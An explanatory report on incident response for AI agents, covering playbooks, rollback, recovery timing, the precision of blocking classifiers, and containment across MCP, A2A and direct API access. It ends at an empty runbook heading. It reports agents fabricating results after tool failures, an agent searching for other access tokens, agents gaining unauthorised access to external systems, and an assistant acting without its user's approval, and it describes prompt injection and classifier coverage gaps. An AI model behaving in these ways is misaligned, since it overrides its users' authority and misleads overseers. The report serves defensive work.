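# Incident response and rollback for AI agents: playbooks, recovery and the measurement of blocked actions

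## What an agent incident is, and how response and blocking are measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which let it run commands, query services and change data outside itself. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate other computer systems. An agent's errors leave effects in the systems it uses, so an organisation that runs one needs a way to stop it, undo what it did and return it to work. Computer security has an established practice for this called incident response, which was developed to deal with intruders and malware. Many organisations also check an agent's actions before they run and block the ones that look unsafe. Measurements of both response and blocking are easy to misread without exact definitions.

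### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the environment and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops asking for tools. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Many of them may change files or other systems, so the final message covers only part of what happened.

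In an invented example, an online retailer's support agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. On Monday evening a developer adds a paragraph about a delayed shipment to the agent's prompt. On Tuesday the agent sends refunds and apologies to customers whose parcels arrived on time.

### Why this is not an outage

In an outage, a service stops answering and monitoring software raises an alarm. At the retailer, the order database answered each query, the payment service accepted each refund and the mail server delivered each message, because every request was valid and came from an account with permission to make it. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, traces the problem to monitoring tools that count a request as successful if it returns HTTP 200, the web's code for success, within the allowed time, regardless of what the content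 means.

Sometimes a tool returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes four queries to one vendor's service that varied only the spelling and format of the filters. The service returned 28,417 results when the query used the vendor's own term for a job level and a comma in the company-size range. With a hyphen instead of the comma, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size range, so it had evidently dropped the filter. Another spelling of the job level returned zero results. All four responses carried code 200 and no error.

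Agents cope badly with faulty tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents recovered correctly from tool failures in only 19–68% of cases, and that in 6–26% of the faulted runs they confidently asserted a result they had never obtained. Warning the agent is not enough if it still acts as though it must give a number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong, and that a short prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%.

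Such faults can last a long time in a running system. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. The tests and checks kept passing through most of the incidents, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People reading the agent's output caught roughly 70% of them. In one case, a logging bug put an error page into the model's input, and the model turned it into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis". These figures come from one operator's system, and Wu included only silent incidents, so they don't show how common silent failures are.

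Reproducing a failure is harder too. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an engineer who replays one of Tuesday's tickets may see the agent handle it correctly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It adds that an incident can arise from the interaction between components that each perform as expected, under conditions that never existed during testing. According to Microsoft's guidance for responders, a single passed test therefore cannot verify a fix, and the team has to keep monitoring after each stage of the repair.

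Changes also accumulate, because each tool call works on what earlier calls left behind. Once the retailer's agent has marked a parcel as lost, later steps will treat it as lost. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore describe an agent incident as a trajectory. They want the record to include the full context the model saw, changes to its memory, the tools it used and the identity under which it made each call. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Wu would add how long the incident went undetected and who noticed it. An organisation will have much of this only if it logs the information as the agent runs. Codex, for instance, replaces an overlong conversation with a shorter version, so the text the agent acted on is gone unless someone kept the original.

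### The response cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the reference text on incident response, Special Publication 800-61. The current version, revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). It replaced the 2012 version, which described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and response took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organizations should not wait until it is over to learn from the incident.

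The new cycle has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover continuous preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from all six go into an improvement category, which is formally part of Identify, and from there back into every function.

| Function | What it covers | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy and authority | A policy names who may halt the agent, including at night |
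| Identify | Knowledge of assets and risks | An inventory lists the agent's tools, accounts and prompt versions |
| Protect | Safeguards | The payment tool refuses refunds above a fixed sum |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible incidents | A support worker connects several puzzled replies from customers |
| Respond | Action on a detected incident | Staff halt the agent and revoke its credentials |
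| Recover | Restoring assets and operations | Staff correct the order records, verify them and restart the agent |
| Improvement (within Identify) | Lessons for all functions | New prompts go to a small group of customers first |

Nelson and colleagues define an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. All seven of their examples involve an attacker. The retailer's case has no attacker, but it can still qualify as a policy violation if a policy states what the agent may do. Microsoft says the established principles of incident response still hold for AI, and names non-determinism and speed as the main changes.

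Playbooks and runbooks turn the cycle into instructions. A playbook is the plan for one type of incident and covers how to recognise it, who decides, what to do and whom to tell. Nelson and colleagues describe playbooks as actionable steps for people to perform in a given scenario. A runbook, a term they do not define, contains the exact technical steps for one task within a playbook. The retailer might have a playbook for "the agent sends wrong messages to customers", under which the shift lead halts the agent, informs the legal department and decides on a correction. That playbook would refer to the runbook for revoking the agent's mail credential, which lists the commands to enter and a way to confirm that they worked. Other playbooks can refer to the same runbook.

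### Version rollback and effect rollback

Rolling back an agent can mean version rollback, which returns it to an earlier model, prompt or configuration, or effect rollback, which undoes the changes it made in the world. Restoring last week's prompt at the retailer is a version rollback. It does not recall the emails already sent, but it stops new errors of the same kind. That is presumably why the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists a return to a prior model under containment, the work of stopping further harm.

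How far effect rollback can go depends on the action. Staff can reset a wrong entry in the order database, but they cannot unsend an email. They have to offset it with a compensating action, such as sending the same customer a correction. This leaves traces of its own, because the customer has now received two messages. Restoring the whole database from an 08:00 backup makes 08:00 the recovery point and erases every genuine order placed after that time, along with the agent's errors.

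### Time to detect, contain and recover

All three times start at the first harmful action. Time to detect ends when a person or system notices the action, time to contain ends when the harm stops growing, and time to recover ends when correct state and service are both restored.

| Tuesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent issues the first wrong refund and sends the first wrong email |
| 11:30 | A support worker notices |
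| 11:50 | Staff halt the agent, but a separate mail job keeps sending what it had queued |
| 12:10 | Staff revoke the mail credential and the sending stops |
| 14:00 | The agent returns to work with last week's prompt |
| 18:00 | Staff finish correcting the records, the refunds and the messages |

The time to detect is 2 hours 30 minutes. The time to contain is 3 hours 10 minutes, because the harm continued after the agent was halted at 11:50. The time to recover is 9 hours.

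For the same Tuesday incident, a company could report a recovery time of 2 hours 30 minutes instead of 9 hours by starting the clock at detection and stopping it when the agent is back in service. Recovery times are comparable across incidents only if both endpoints match. Staff also have to reconstruct the starting point afterwards by finding the first harmful action in the logs, and if they miss an earlier one, all three figures will be too short.

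### Where unsafe actions come from

Blocking is meant to stop an unsafe action before any of these clocks starts. An unsafe action is a tool call that would cause harm and that the user or organisation did not authorise, so the same command can be unsafe in one session and harmless in another. A permission classifier is a model that allows or blocks each proposed call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces the user's approval in the company's coding agent, and gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

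The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may redirect it by planting instructions in a file, web page or tool result, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

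Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager help and honest mistakes. When the classifier ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model, Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment in practice. That should not settle the question, because Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to external systems.

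The source makes little difference to blocking, since the defence is to stop the action in every case, but it matters more for the response. After a prompt injection, staff have to find and remove the planted text, or the restarted agent will read it again. After an honest mistake, clearer names for test and production systems may be enough. Staff cannot always tell the source from the logs. One agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, which could be read as overeagerness or as a mistake.

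### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose the retailer puts a classifier in front of its agent, and reviewers later determine whether each of 10,000 actions it checked should have been blocked. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Four figures follow from the table:

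- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks: 199 / 9,950 = 2%.
- The false negative rate is the share of unsafe actions that it allows: 10 / 50 = 20%.
- Precision is the share of blocked actions that were in fact unsafe: 40 / 239, or about 17%.
- The base rate is the share of all reviewed actions that are unsafe: 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

It may seem odd that a check with a false positive rate of 2% is wrong about five times out of six when it blocks something. The reason is the base rate. Harmless actions outnumber unsafe ones by 199 to 1, so even a small share of them swamps the 40 correct blocks. With b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

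precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

If 5% of the actions were unsafe instead of 0.5%, the same classifier would block 400 unsafe and 190 harmless actions, and its precision would rise to 68%.

Real figures rarely come from one complete table, because someone would have to judge the thousands of allowed actions as well as the blocked ones. Anthropic, for example, measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on employees' ordinary tool calls and a false negative rate of 17% on a separate set of 52 overeager actions. These two rates aren't enough to calculate precision, because the base rate of overeager actions can't be calculated from either sample.

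The table also leaves out every action that never reached the check. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass through the check. In Anthropic's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier; the edits are exempt because the user can review them through version control. Codex's sandbox, as Bolin notes, applies only to the agent's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the retailer's agent took 40,000 actions and only 10,000 reached the classifier, coverage was 25%, and an unsafe refund among the other 30,000 would not change any figure in the table.

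## What a response playbook for agents contains

When a check misses an unsafe action, or the action never reaches the check, staff have to rely on a playbook. The most detailed public guide to writing one is CoSAI's framework of October 2025, which sets out the parts of a playbook and includes six samples. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is more abstract and concerns how well an organisation can observe and control its AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is a long list of security practices for agents. One is to develop and test procedures for a compromised agent, but the document has no template for them.

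NIST was still planning its guidance in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, with a workstream for each. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, was a preliminary draft of broader security guidance. NIST was still analysing more than 1,400 comments on it (NIST, 2026).

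Most of this material assumes an attacker. CoSAI lists unexpected actions by agents among its incident types, but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte Italy consultants, defines an AI security incident as a compromise through AI-specific attack vectors, which excludes mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report of such a mistake. An assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not reverse. Raunak and Cihon's second category could include such a case, although they intend to focus on national security and public safety.

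### The parts of a playbook

CoSAI wants each playbook to contain six parts:

- a description of the incident type;
- the alerts and reporting channels through which staff would learn of it;
- criteria for its severity, and the people to notify;
- a checklist of immediate containment steps;
- technical procedures for removing the cause and restoring the system;
- a communication plan with message templates approved in advance.

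CoSAI tells responders to judge an incident's severity by its reach, regulatory exposure and effect on customers, but provides no scale. Meghnagi and colleagues describe one from the security project OWASP. Staff score an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five categories: the AI's functioning, data confidentiality and integrity, availability, reputation and finance, and repair effort. The highest score becomes the incident's overall severity.

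Suppose the retailer's agent emails one customer's order history to another. Staff might score the incident 1, 3, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 1.8, which looks minor, but the rule rates the incident a 3 because of the leaked data. The drawback is that one inflated score is enough to alert management. Meghnagi and colleagues also want severity to reflect what the agent could have reached as well as what it did, which is sensible before anyone knows how many messages went out.

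### Who may stop the agent

CoSAI's responsibility matrix assigns people to each activity. For taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, meaning they make the decision and answer for it. An AI engineer carries it out, the legal department advises, and the communications staff are kept informed. For external statements, the legal department is accountable and the communications staff do the work.

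CoSAI offers the matrix as an example to adapt, and it needs adapting for an I/O-heavy agent that sends hundreds of emails an hour.

 

Consulting a lawyer at 3 a.m. takes time, and during the delay the agent can release data that nobody can recall. An unnecessary halt only interrupts service for some hours. It therefore makes sense to let the most junior person on shift halt the agent alone, and to let only the incident commander restart it. An automatic rule can act sooner than a person, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends mechanisms that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

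### How much to switch off

CoSAI's advice on short-term containment depends on how the system is built.

| System | Containment steps |
|---|---|
| Model alone | Validate inputs, filter content, reduce the randomness of the output |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate the session, purge the conversation history |
| Model that retrieves documents and adds them to its prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) | Quarantine the data source, validate what the search returns |
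| Agent with tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation |
| Agent with tools and retrieval | Combine these steps |

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants staff to isolate the smallest possible unit, such as one external service or the agent's ability to write to memory, and leave the rest running. This depends on observability (how well staff can follow the system's decisions and data) and controllability (how precisely they can intervene). With both, they can find the faulty part and isolate it. If they can control the system but not observe it, they have to shut down too much because they cannot locate the cause. Staff who can only observe the system cannot stop the harm. A system with neither property is unmanaged, which is the most dangerous of the four states.

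The Japanese book proposes eventually giving much of this work to another AI, an "Incident Judge" that infers the cause and selects the narrowest containment. In one of its scenarios, the response ends before any person intervenes. But CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in an investigation, and Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a model's own safeguards may make it refuse to analyse a malicious prompt.

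The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a more cautious default, in which agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. A playbook can combine the two approaches by having staff halt the whole agent while the cause is unknown, then restore the unaffected functions once they have found it.

### Records, and when to copy them

Since a rerun may not reproduce the error, the evidence has to come from records, and CoSAI lists the fields to log. For a misdirected email, the most useful are these:

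| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and user prompts | Which instructions the model was following |
| Raw output | What the model wrote, which it may never write again |
| Model name and version | Whether an update preceded the first error |
| Tool calls | Which customer the agent looked up and which address it used |
| Retrieved documents | Whether a wrong or planted text reached the model |
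| Identity | Which person or machine account made each call |
| Time and trace identifier | Which lookup, output and email belonged to the same task |

The shorter minimum list from Meghnagi and colleagues leaves out the model version and includes the queries to the retrieval system instead of the documents it returned. If someone edits a document after the incident, the query alone would not show what the agent had read.

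Some containment steps destroy this evidence. Resetting an agent's memory may erase the planted instruction that caused the incident, and deleting the conversation removes the context in which the agent acted on it. CoSAI therefore calls for forensic copies before containment, including the model's weights and the state of the database that the agent searches. A company that rents its model cannot copy the weights and can only record the exact version.

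Copying evidence before containment matters only for steps that erase something. Revoking the mail credential leaves the memory intact, so staff can revoke it first, then copy the memory, then reset it. If they waited for the copies before revoking the credential, the agent could go on sending emails. None of CoSAI's six samples contains a separate step for copying evidence before containment. The one for planted memories quarantines the session first and mentions a memory snapshot only in the alert that follows.

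The records also need protection from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Customers' prompts contain personal data, so Meghnagi and colleagues advise strict access controls, limited retention and masking where feasible.

### Playbooks that software can run

Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) is a standard from the organisation OASIS for writing playbooks as structured data. A CACAO playbook consists of steps that specify which steps can follow. An action step can contain a script for a computer or an instruction for a person. Other steps branch on a condition, run several actions at once, or call another playbook. Organisations can share playbooks and sign them digitally so that recipients can detect tampering.

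CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection starts with a scan of user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration. If the scan finds an injected instruction, the playbook suspends the session when the source is a user's message, filters or re-ranks the retrieved text when it is a web page, and takes the agent offline when it is the agent's configuration. All three branches end with an alert to the security team and a log entry, with no step for deciding when the agent may return.

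The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) described the samples as immediately usable, each with detection methods, triage criteria, containment steps and recovery procedures. But the sample for poisoned training data has no containment or recovery steps and ends once a person has reviewed the anomaly scores. The other five use the playbook type "incident-response" and a step called "decision", neither of which appears in the framework's own lists of CACAO types. Software that enforces those lists would reject these five, so they are better read as outlines.

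### Reporting deadlines

CoSAI names several reporting laws and leaves their deadlines to legal counsel. A playbook should nevertheless state them, because the clock can start while staff are still investigating. These are the periods in the statutes most likely to come up, as of October 2026:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
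| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

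An amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Meghnagi and colleagues describe 2026 as the year the Act's regime becomes operational, which is out of date for these systems. A lawyer should confirm which date applies to a given product.

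The retailer rents its model, so the Californian and New York laws apply to its supplier. A customer support agent would not normally count as high-risk. The GDPR therefore sets the shortest reporting deadline the retailer is likely to face.

### Evidence that playbooks help

The guidance reflects expert agreement. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through a scenario, and technical drills with measured response times. Neither CoSAI nor Meghnagi and colleagues report how long teams took to respond with and without a playbook. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) expressly does not offer a list of best practices. It compares hypothetical companies before and after they adopt its approach.

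One of CoSAI's case studies shows that adopting a security framework does not ensure that an organization will notice an intrusion. Capital One had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework before an intruder took the data of more than 106 million people from its cloud storage in 2019. The bank had logs of the intrusion but learned of it from an outsider.

In the retailer's Tuesday incident, only 40 minutes of the 3 hours 10 minutes of delay fell between detection and containment. Perfect instructions for halting the agent and revoking its credential could have saved at most those 40 minutes. The part of a playbook on detection therefore deserves at least as much work as the part on what staff should do after an alarm.

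### A playbook for records sent to the wrong recipient

The following playbook is for the retailer's support agent. Its thresholds are invented, and a real version would add a name, a deputy and a phone number for each role.

The incident type is any message in which the agent sends one customer's records to someone else. Staff may learn of it from a customer's complaint, but they should also have an automatic alert that compares the customer number on the records with the recipient's. Checking the email address alone is not enough, because the agent can write to the right person but include another customer's order.

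| Severity | Condition | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail tool refused the message before it left | Shift lead |
| 2 | One customer's order details reached one wrong person | Shift lead, who informs the data protection officer at once |
| 3 | Records of 2 to 100 customers went out, or any message contained payment data | Head of customer service, as incident commander |
| 4 | Records of more than 100 customers went out, or messages continue after the halt | Incident commander, with the managing director |

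Where an incident fits several levels, the highest applies. Until staff know how many messages went out, they treat it as level 3.

1. The shift lead halts the agent, revokes its mail credential and freezes the outgoing mail queue, without asking for permission. Nobody restarts the agent or clears its memory.
2. The shift lead notes the time and calls the incident commander, the on-call engineer and the data protection officer.
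3. The engineer copies the prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieved documents, memory and mail queue to storage that the agent cannot reach, and records the model and prompt versions.
4. The engineer checks every message since the last change to the agent. If the first of them is already wrong, the search goes further back. The incident commander sets the severity from the result.
5. The data protection officer decides whether to notify the regulator and the affected customers, and keeps track of the 72 hours. The communications lead sends the approved messages and asks each wrong recipient to delete the records and confirm it. The agent writes none of these messages.
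6. The engineer removes the cause. If the agent had searched by surname and picked the first match, for example, the lookup tool would now require an order number.

The incident commander may switch the agent back on when all of these conditions hold:

- The engineer can explain from the records how the error happened.
- The agent has handled each failed ticket correctly 20 times in a test system, and has passed the usual tests on ordinary tickets.
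- The mail tool refuses any attached record whose customer number differs from the recipient's, whatever the model requests.
- The agent has a new mail credential, and the data protection officer has raised no objection.

The agent then returns in stages. At first it only drafts messages, and a person approves each one. After 500 drafts without a misdirected record, it may send messages itself.

When an error has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n, or 0.6% after 500 drafts without an error. At 2,000 messages a day, that rate would mean 12 misdirected messages daily. The refusal built into the mail tool therefore matters more than the trial period, and the automatic alert stays on after the trial ends. A single confirmed misdirected record at any stage halts the agent again.

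## Fitting the playbook to the protocol the agent acts through

Under the retailer's playbook, the shift lead halts the agent and revokes its mail credential. What this stops depends on how the agent reaches the mail service. It may call a mail tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. It may hand the job to another company's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents. Or it may run commands and call the mail service's API directly.

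### How an agent reaches tools through MCP

In MCP, a client inside the agent's harness sends requests to a server, which carries them out, for example by sending an email. A local server runs on the same computer as the client and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server receives requests over HTTP. The latest revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, described it as current in September.

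That revision changed how staff cut a connection. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the revision removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. A step such as "end the session" in a runbook written for an earlier revision no longer does anything, so staff have to make every further request fail instead.

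A gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its traffic, is a good place to do this. HTTP requests must now name the method and the tool in their headers, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says gateways can use these headers to authorise requests. The retailer could block the tool that sends email and leave order lookups running. Local servers bypass the gateway because their messages never leave the computer.

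To learn which tools exist, the client sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that this list may change over time and that the server announces changes only to clients that have subscribed to them. Clients may also keep an old list for a period the server sets, five minutes in the specification's example. An agent may therefore keep calling a tool after staff have withdrawn it, which does no harm if the server rejects the calls.

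Changes that nobody reviewed are a bigger problem. The operator of a remote server can reword a tool's description at any time, and the model reads that description as part of its prompt. Comparing each new tool list with an approved copy would catch the rewording, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged description.

### Why a "read-only" label proves little

A server can attach four hints about a tool's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on these annotations gives the value a client should assume when a hint is missing:

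| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Nothing verifies the hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it knows it can't trust. The outcome was that each client decides how much weight to give a hint. The project recommends technical limits, such as a sandbox or network controls, when a guarantee is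 needed.

After an incident, staff should not use the hints to decide which calls to review, because the compromised server supplied them. Even if a tool is correctly labelled read-only, it can still show one customer's orders to another.

The idempotent hint matters when a connection breaks. Since July, a client can no longer resume a broken response and has to resend the request under a new ID. If the server had already issued a refund when the connection broke, the second request may issue another one. The two refunds will then appear in the logs as separate requests, so staff have to compare order numbers to find the duplicate.

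### Issuing and revoking tokens

Authorisation is optional in MCP. For remote servers that use it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the following sequence:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it with code 401 and directs the client to information about the authorisation server, which issues its tokens.
2. The client opens that authorisation server in the user's browser and names the MCP server it wants to use. The user approves.
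3. The authorisation server gives the client an access token. It may add a refresh token, with which the client can obtain further access tokens without asking the user again.
4. The client attaches the access token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

The specification leaves revocation to whoever runs the authorisation server, so the retailer's runbook needs the exact command or settings page for each server. Revoking a refresh token prevents renewal, but an access token may keep working until it expires if the MCP server checks only its signature and expiry time. With one-hour tokens, an agent that renewed at 12:05 could keep making calls until 13:05, even if staff revoked its refresh token at 12:10. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements recommend short-lived access tokens to reduce the damage from a leak, and these would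 also reduce how long an agent can keep acting after revocation.

A local server takes its credentials from the computer's environment instead. No authorisation server controls its access, so staff have to revoke its key at the mail service.

Remote servers also have their own keys. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token on to another service, because this could bypass security controls and blur the audit trail. The retailer's agent therefore has a token for the MCP server, and the MCP server has a separate key for the mail service. Revoking the agent's token is enough if the agent is at fault, but a compromised server could still use its own key.

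### What cancelling does

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client cancels a request to a local server by sending a message with the request's ID, and a request to a remote server by closing the response stream. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or cannot cancel that kind of request. Cancelling does not undo work already done. If one call tells the server to send 200 emails and the cancellation takes effect after the 80th, the remaining 120 are not sent, but the 80 customers who were emailed still need a correction.

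Cancelling a request can also leave a gap in the evidence. The server should not answer a cancelled request, and the client should ignore an answer that arrives late. That answer might have been the client's only sign that a refund went through. The harness should log late answers even though the agent ignores them, and staff should treat the outcome of every cancelled request as unknown until they have checked the payment service.

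For long jobs, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets the server answer a call at once with a task ID and continue working in the background. The client then asks for the task's status, which is working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. "Completed" includes calls in which the tool reported an error, so an investigator has to read the result as well as the status.

Halting the agent does not stop such a task, because the server has already answered the original request. The client has to send a separate tasks/cancel request. The server must acknowledge it but need not stop the work, so the task may still end as completed. The extension lets the client delete its own records of a task as soon as it requests cancellation, and the July revision removed the request that listed all tasks. If an agent discards its task IDs, staff therefore cannot query the server about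 what happened to those tasks. The harness should save every ID outside the agent's memory and keep checking each task until it reaches a final state.

A server can hold a shopping basket, an open browser or a database transaction under an identifier that the agent passes back on each call. These stay open after the agent stops or disconnects, until they expire or someone closes them.

The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that clients log their tool use. The July revision deprecated MCP's own logging feature and suggested replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logs and traces. It also documented fields for a trace identifier sent with each request. If the client and server both record this identifier, staff can match the agent's call to what the server did.

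The choice of where to cut an MCP connection therefore comes down to what must stop:

| Where staff cut access | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | New calls by this agent | Background tasks, and calls by other agents |
| The gateway | Calls over HTTP from every agent behind it | Local servers, and the remote server's use of its own keys |
| The authorisation server | New and renewed tokens | Calls with an access token that has not expired |
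| The MCP server | Calls from every agent | Jobs it has already passed to other services |
| The mail service | New requests with the server's key | Messages already queued |

### Work handed to another organisation's agent

Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, as Bhagwat writes in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (2026). An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a message, and the receiving agent can open a task that has its own ID.

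Bhagwat counts eight task states. A task may be submitted, working, waiting for input or waiting for authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The calling agent can follow the task by asking for its status, keeping a stream open or receiving notifications.

A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. To investigate, the retailer would have the messages it exchanged, the states the task passed through and whatever the other agent delivered. The other agent's tool calls would be in its organisation's logs, if it kept any.

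A2A has a CancelTask request, but it doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says callers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, "if supported", but a lack of updates doesn't prove that the task has ended. The software company Vectara returns the task's state after a cancellation, or error 409 if the task had already ended. Staff should save this reply because it shows whether the request came too late. If they have lost the task's ID, they may be able to find it with the ListTasks request in A2A version 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation includes in its summary of the new version.

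Cancelling a task is much less certain to work when the second agent has passed the work on. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a courier's agent to collect 300 parcels, and the courier's agent gives 120 of them to a subcontractor's agent. If the retailer then finds that the collections were a mistake, it can cancel only its task with the courier. The courier's agent may report "cancelled" while the subcontractor's vans are still on the road. The retailer has no task ID or credential for the subcontractor and may not know that the subcontractor is involved.

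The retailer can revoke any access it gave the courier's agent, for example to customers' addresses. For anything else, it needs a person at the courier to act. The playbook should contain the courier's emergency number, and the contract should require the courier to pass cancellations on, list any tasks it delegated and keep its logs for a fixed period. The retailer can also limit the damage beforehand by handing over 30 parcels at a time and checking each batch before releasing the next, so that a mistake leaves at most 30 collections that it can't undo itself.

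### Commands and direct API calls

An agent with a shell acts with the permissions of the account it runs under. The harness can kill a running command, but a background process the command started may survive. The effects left behind depend on the command. A database discards an uncommitted transaction, but an interrupted deletion leaves some files already deleted. The harness cannot stop an API request that has already reached another service.

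The harness's log can be misleading when the agent writes and runs a script, because it may show only one command even if the script made 4,000 changes. Staff then need the script, which the agent may have deleted, and the audit log of each service the script contacted. Audit logs record the account or key used for each change, so if the agent shares a key with employees, its changes are hard to tell apart from theirs.

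A separate key for each agent solves this and makes the agent easier to stop. Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, can use a long-lived API key, which an administrator typically creates under a user or service account. Revoking the key does not affect the user. But until somebody revokes it, the service will accept the key from anyone who has it, even if the agent has been halted.

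The most dependable place to cut direct access is the service that receives the calls. On 17 June 2026, Salesforce announced that it had disabled the connection between its platform and Klue Battlecards, an outside app, after detecting activity that may have exposed customers' data. This cut off the app for every customer, and none could reconnect it until Salesforce allowed it. Cloudflare acted from the customer's side in 2025, after an attacker had reached its support cases in Salesforce. It disconnected all outside integrations from Salesforce, issued new secrets for all services and reconstructed what the attacker had done between 9 and 17 August. Either the service or the customer can cut off an agent that uses an API key in the same way, though neither of these incidents involved an agent that had gone wrong.

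### A runbook for a compromised or faulty MCP server

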